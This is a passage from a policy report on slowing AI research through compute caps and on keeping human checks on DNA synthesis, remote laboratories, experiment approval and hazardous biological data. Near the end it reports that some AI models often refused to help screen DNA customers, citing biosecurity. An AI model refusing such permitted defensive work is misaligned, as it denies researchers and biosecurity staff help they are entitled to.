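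This reply is convincing only while Chinese developers depend on American advances, so it weakens as they catch up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland accepts that the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

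*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), an introduction for the general public, also argues that a one-sided slowdown would not work. Each country may prefer that both slow down, but neither wants to do so alone, so each needs a way to check the other's chips. A slowdown would at least have public support in the United States, where 64 percent of adults said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

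### Unused chips, safety research and trade secrets

A cap might also lead to a jump in the speed of software progress if it ended suddenly. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would keep buying chips and use more of them to serve customers. If the end of the cap returned the share for research from 15 percent to 64, research compute would more than quadruple. By the same formula as before, software progress would become about two to four times as fast, depending on how much of the labour was AI. Leicht raises a similar concern about a complete pause, which he thinks could leave the world in a worse position when development resumed.

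Raising the share in steps would avoid the overnight jump. Capping research also prevents some of the build-up, because researchers discover fewer methods while the cap lasts. A rule that delayed only large training runs would let both chips and methods accumulate. But removing the cap gradually requires a regulator that still has authority over the pace, and a company under commercial pressure would want its chips back quickly.

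Safety researchers need experiments too, and OpenAI argues that automated research could help to solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. In Larsen and Dean's example, safety and other exempt research gets 11 percent of the compute instead of 4. However, they count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer, so the cap might apply to a project that changed how models learn in order to make them safer. A looser definition would protect such projects but make it easier for companies to label ordinary research as safety work. Slower progress would also give safety researchers longer to study each generation of models, but it would delay the medical and scientific help that the next generation could provide.

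Companies also worry that audits would expose their secrets, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. An auditor who checks research logs would see which code and data each experiment used, and a leak would help competitors and undermine the purpose of the cap. The public would need only the totals. Cunningham and colleagues' list of figures that companies could feasibly publish includes the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and AI researchers. A sudden rise in the share for training might still reveal that a large new model was coming. Companies could avoid this by publishing the totals a few months late, as long as the auditor and the regulator saw them immediately.

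## Keeping human checks on laboratories, materials and data

A cap on experiment compute would slow AI research as a whole. In biology and chemistry, overseers usually want to stop only a few dangerous experiments. The five tests for a compute limit still apply, but here a check binds if it prevents a dangerous experiment that would otherwise have happened, even if it doesn't slow research in general.

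To run an experiment designed by an AI system, a researcher may need to buy DNA, hire a laboratory, get approval for the work and find data to guide it. Overseers can add a check at each step. The rules on DNA are the most developed.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that build the sequence they specify and post it to them. Before building it, companies that screen orders check the customer and compare the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that the main standards share two levels of scrutiny. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, when an order includes a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

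IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, explains why DNA is a good place for a check. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Engineering a dangerous pathogen almost always requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it shows who the customer is and what they want, whereas an order for pipettes gives almost no indication of their purpose.

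On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software tested by NIST, the federal standards agency. The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

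The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories that use private money. According to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, some older American laws apply regardless of who funds the work, but only to certain regulated or export-controlled sequences. Enforcement may also be weak at first. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy, 王 (2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the change but doubts that NIST will have the money for all the work it must do quickly.

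Congress could close the gap by passing either of two bipartisan bills that would extend screening to private buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter supporting such a law, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it, because those that already screen compete with others that don't pay for screening.

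The EU and the UK still rely mostly on voluntary screening. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only a first debate on that regulation in June 2026, and an Austrian Parliament register lists a further working paper from September. The British government has published guidance for suppliers and, according to IFP, has made mandatory screening a priority.

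National rules cover only part of the market. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, with 25 percent in the United States, 11 percent in the EU and 33 percent in China. IFP also modelled how protection changes as more companies adopt screening. Raising adoption from 10 to 20 percent of companies made little difference, but protection improved rapidly once adoption passed 50 to 60 percent. Universal screening in the United States and the EU would cover only 36 percent of companies. Adding China would bring the total to 69 percent, close to the 80 percent that IFP recommends.

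These percentages give equal weight to small and large companies, so they may misrepresent the share of DNA that companies screen. American rules can also influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American researchers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had begun using better screening software for this reason.

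Outsiders can test whether screening works. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that two organisations have offered suppliers a blinded pass-or-fail test since October 2025. Under the new American policy, NIST will test software and suppliers. Screening is easier to verify than a cap on experiment compute, because an auditor can check a supplier by sending a test order but has to search for hidden chips to check a cap.

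### What screening costs

Most of the cost of screening an order comes from checking the customer rather than comparing the sequence with a database. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British figures of £0.10 per gene-length order to check the sequence and £0.95 to check the customer. When the software flags an order, the customer check costs £73. If the £0.95 is an average over all orders, no more than about one order in 77 can get the £73 check.

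AI can do much of the work of screening customers who order sequences of concern. Acelas and colleagues gave five AI models the profiles of 41 customers, based on real researchers, each with an imaginary order for such a sequence. The models had to confirm the customer's employer and email address, search sanctions lists and find earlier research that would explain the order. Two specialists did the same checks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about which details to flag 90.2 percent of the time, and the specialists were right 89.0 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

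The check cost $14.04 per customer by hand and $1.18 with AI, including a person's decision about whether to ship. A gene-length order usually costs $70 to $210, according to IFP, so a manual check would add 7 to 20 percent and an AI-assisted one less than 2 percent. Neither cost includes writing to a customer for more documents, which is probably the slowest part for a researcher whose order the software has flagged.

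A cheap AI-assisted check may also involve very little human attention. The model accounts for about $0.23 of the AI-assisted figure, which leaves roughly $0.95 for the human reviewer. That pays for about one minute at the $54 an hour that Acelas and colleagues assume.

A British cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites estimates that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, or £150 million a year after costs, implying a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefit depends on how likely somebody is to cause a pandemic with synthetic DNA, which is very hard to estimate because nobody is known to have used it to build a biological weapon.

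### Customer checks at remote laboratories

A customer can also send instructions to a laboratory instead of ordering materials. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes "cloud labs" as fully automated laboratories, paired with AI agents, that companies offer to remote customers. Contract research organisations provide a similar service with human staff.

Remote laboratories need to know who their customers are because they supply practical skill that a customer may lack. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with AI advice still struggled to complete laboratory work by hand. Inexperience is less of a barrier at a remote laboratory, which does the physical work for every customer it accepts.

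A check would work much as it does for DNA orders. The laboratory would confirm the customer's identity and institution, compare the requested work with a list of hazardous materials and procedures, and keep a record. Staff would ask for a biosafety approval or an explanation only when a request raised concerns.

AI agents complicate the identity check because an agent has no employer, publications or biosafety approval, so the laboratory has to identify the person or institution responsible for it. IFP proposes a credential that a researcher could earn once and use with DNA suppliers and AI platforms. If remote laboratories accepted it too, an agent could place orders under the credential of the researcher using it, and the laboratory would know whom to contact about a strange request.

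There is much less law on this than on DNA. American rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins require laboratories to register and the government to vet people with access. British and EU safety laws also restrict what a laboratory may handle. These rules apply to remote laboratories too, but they were written for people working on the premises, not for a customer's software sending instructions from elsewhere. IFP lists cloud laboratories and contract research organisations among the next places to secure, after DNA suppliers. For now, laboratories largely decide for themselves how carefully to check ordinary customers.

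These checks should add little expense. A customer of a remote laboratory usually buys a series of experiments, so one identity check can cover many of them. Staff also see much of what customers request already. In the protein project at Ginkgo Bioworks, people wrote the machine procedures and had to buy every new ingredient that GPT-5 suggested, which gave them a chance to question anything hazardous. This human review would become more important, and harder to do well, if AI systems took over writing the procedures.

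### Human approval before an experiment runs

A person can approve the whole project before it starts, or each batch of experiments before the machines run it. Most of the relevant law concerns whole projects, and it applies whether a person or an AI system designed the work.

In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk research with pathogens. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy ends federal funding for seven such categories. An independent board, instead of the funding agencies, will now review other projects that might fall under the policy. The policy covers only federally funded research, and Congress would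 have to pass a law before the government could regulate private work.

The EU sorts laboratory work on genetically modified microorganisms into four classes of risk. A laboratory needs the authorities' consent before it begins work in the top two classes, regardless of who funds it, but can start the safest work with much less paperwork. Britain has a similar system. These rules generally let each laboratory decide whether a person must approve every batch of experiments that an AI system proposes.

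The time needed to approve batches depends on what the reviewer has to read. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 designed 36,000 mixtures. Reviewing each one for a minute would have taken 600 hours, or 75 working days. Reviewing each of the 580 plates for ten minutes would have taken about 12 days. Approving the list of ingredients once, and again whenever GPT-5 wanted a new one, would have taken far less time and covered most of the danger, which depends mainly on what goes into the mixtures. The last rounds lasted about 20 days each, so even if approval had delayed a whole round by a day, it would have made the round only 5 percent longer.

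The quantum-dot laboratory in North Carolina measures its product every half second, so a person could not approve every change of recipe in time. Its staff could instead approve a range of chemicals, temperatures and flow rates, and have the machine stop if the software's instructions fall outside it. This works well when experts understand the whole range in advance, but less well in exploratory biology, where the purpose of an experiment is to find surprising results.

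Approval protects people only if reviewers pay attention. A reviewer who has approved several hundred harmless batches may stop checking them closely, especially when a delay leaves expensive robots idle. If a laboratory asked for approval only when the materials or procedures changed, its reviewers would have fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

The American policy shows how much research a badly defined boundary can delay. According to 虎嗅网, 40 projects that the government halted in 2025 over possible gain-of-function research (work that could make a pathogen more dangerous) remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some are studies of antibodies. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen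 Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports the same worry among other supporters of regulation, who fear that vague wording will make the rules harder to understand.

### Restricting the most hazardous data

Biologists publish most of their data openly, and AI models learn from it. A tiered system would leave nearly all of that data open and restrict a small part, such as detailed measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous to people. Researchers would have to show who they were and why they needed the restricted data, and might have to analyse it on a secure computer. Many archives already restrict access to patients' genomes this way to protect privacy.

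For hazardous biological data, such tiers are mostly a proposal. American, EU and British export controls cover some technical information about dangerous pathogens, but they generally exempt basic research and anything already public. The Biotech Act text published by the Council of the EU would let a group of advisers raise concerns about an AI model that seemed to pose a serious biological risk. Those concerns could reach the EU's AI Office, but they would be about the finished model, not its training data.

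AI developers can also leave hazardous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of many species, excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. That decision applies only to their model, and other developers are free to choose differently.

Leaving material out of a model's training data helps only if the model can't infer it from the rest. A model that understands programming already knows much of what it needs for hacking, whereas some facts about a pathogen come only from laboratory measurements. A model that has never seen those measurements, and has learned nothing else that implies them, can't work them out by reasoning better. This is a reason to expect restrictions to work better on rare biological data than on hacking material. Restrictions also have to come early, because nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it.

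Researchers who study dangerous diseases would be most affected. They would have to apply for data that they can now download, and their AI tools would know less about their subject. Safety measures in AI models already cause a similar problem. Acelas and colleagues had to leave several models out of their study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the models often refused to help screen DNA customers, citing biosecurity.

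### Delays that protect and delays that don't

A delay helps protect against a dangerous experiment if somebody uses the time to learn something that could stop it. For example, a DNA supplier might hold a flagged order while its staff check whether the customer runs a vaccine laboratory, then use the answer to decide whether to ship.

IFP points out that a researcher who orders from three suppliers now has to pass three separate checks. At $14.04 each, they cost about $42, and the last two mostly confirm what the first found. A repeat check may occasionally catch a mistake, but one careful check with a shared credential would probably catch more for less money. Removing most of the extra delay would therefore speed up research without making anyone less safe.

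The halted tuberculosis projects are harder to classify. A review might find a real danger in some of them. But the longer a project waits without anybody examining it, the more of its delay is friction.

### When slower medicine costs lives

The best argument against keeping these checks is that patients die while they wait for new treatments. If a drug would prevent 12,000 deaths a year, each month of delay results in 1,000 deaths. Nobody can name these patients, but their deaths matter as much as deaths in an attack would, and the attack may never happen.

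Faster research strengthens the argument against checks, because the same delay becomes a larger share of the total time. A one-month check adds less than 1 percent to ten years of clinical development, but would add about 4 percent if AI and better trials cut that to two years. The checks also most affect work that would protect people in a pandemic, because vaccine researchers often need sequences from dangerous pathogens. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

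Supporters of the checks reply that the checks can be limited to a small class of work. According to IFP, about 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause disease in people, and only a small fraction of those seriously threaten public health, agriculture or national security. Most drug projects never use these pathogens. The 26 months of recruitment planned for rentosertib, for example, do not depend on how carefully a DNA supplier checks its customers.

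Screening DNA orders could add very little delay on average. If a supplier flagged one order in 77 and held each flagged order for a week, the average order would wait about two hours longer. Governments can also add a check while speeding up other steps in developing medicines. The EU's Biotech Act would require DNA screening and shorten the approval process for clinical trials.

This reply is convincing for DNA screening, where software can flag the few orders that need attention and the rest can ship almost immediately. It is weaker for the American policy on pathogen research, which appears to cover all pathogens rather than a specific list. Researchers who cannot tell in advance whether a rule applies to them may never start safe and useful projects, and average waiting times would not include these.

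The table shows how each check, and a cap on all of a company's experiment compute, rates on the five tests. The ratings are judgements, and those for remote laboratories and data rest on the least evidence.

| Limit | Does it bind? | Can outsiders observe it? | Is it hard to replace? | What useful work does it delay? | How long will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Yes, where suppliers screen | Yes, with test orders | Fairly hard | Little, mostly research on dangerous pathogens | Years, if governments make it law and keep updating it |
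| Customer checks at remote laboratories | Only a little so far, but more as these laboratories spread | Partly, through laboratory records | Moderately hard | Little | Years, if laboratories adopt a common standard |
| Human approval of experiments | Yes, if reviewers pay attention | Partly, through project records | Hard, if machines will not run without it | Little with clear boundaries, a lot with vague ones | Uncertain, because faster research adds pressure to skip it |
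| Restricted access to hazardous data | Perhaps, for rare data that come only from laboratories | Poorly, unless developers open their training data to auditors | Depends on whether models can work out what is missing | Some research on dangerous diseases | Until somebody publishes the data or measures it again |
| Experiment compute | Probably | Yes, with audited accounts | Disputed | A lot, including some safety research | About a year at a fixed level, longer if regulators keep lowering it |
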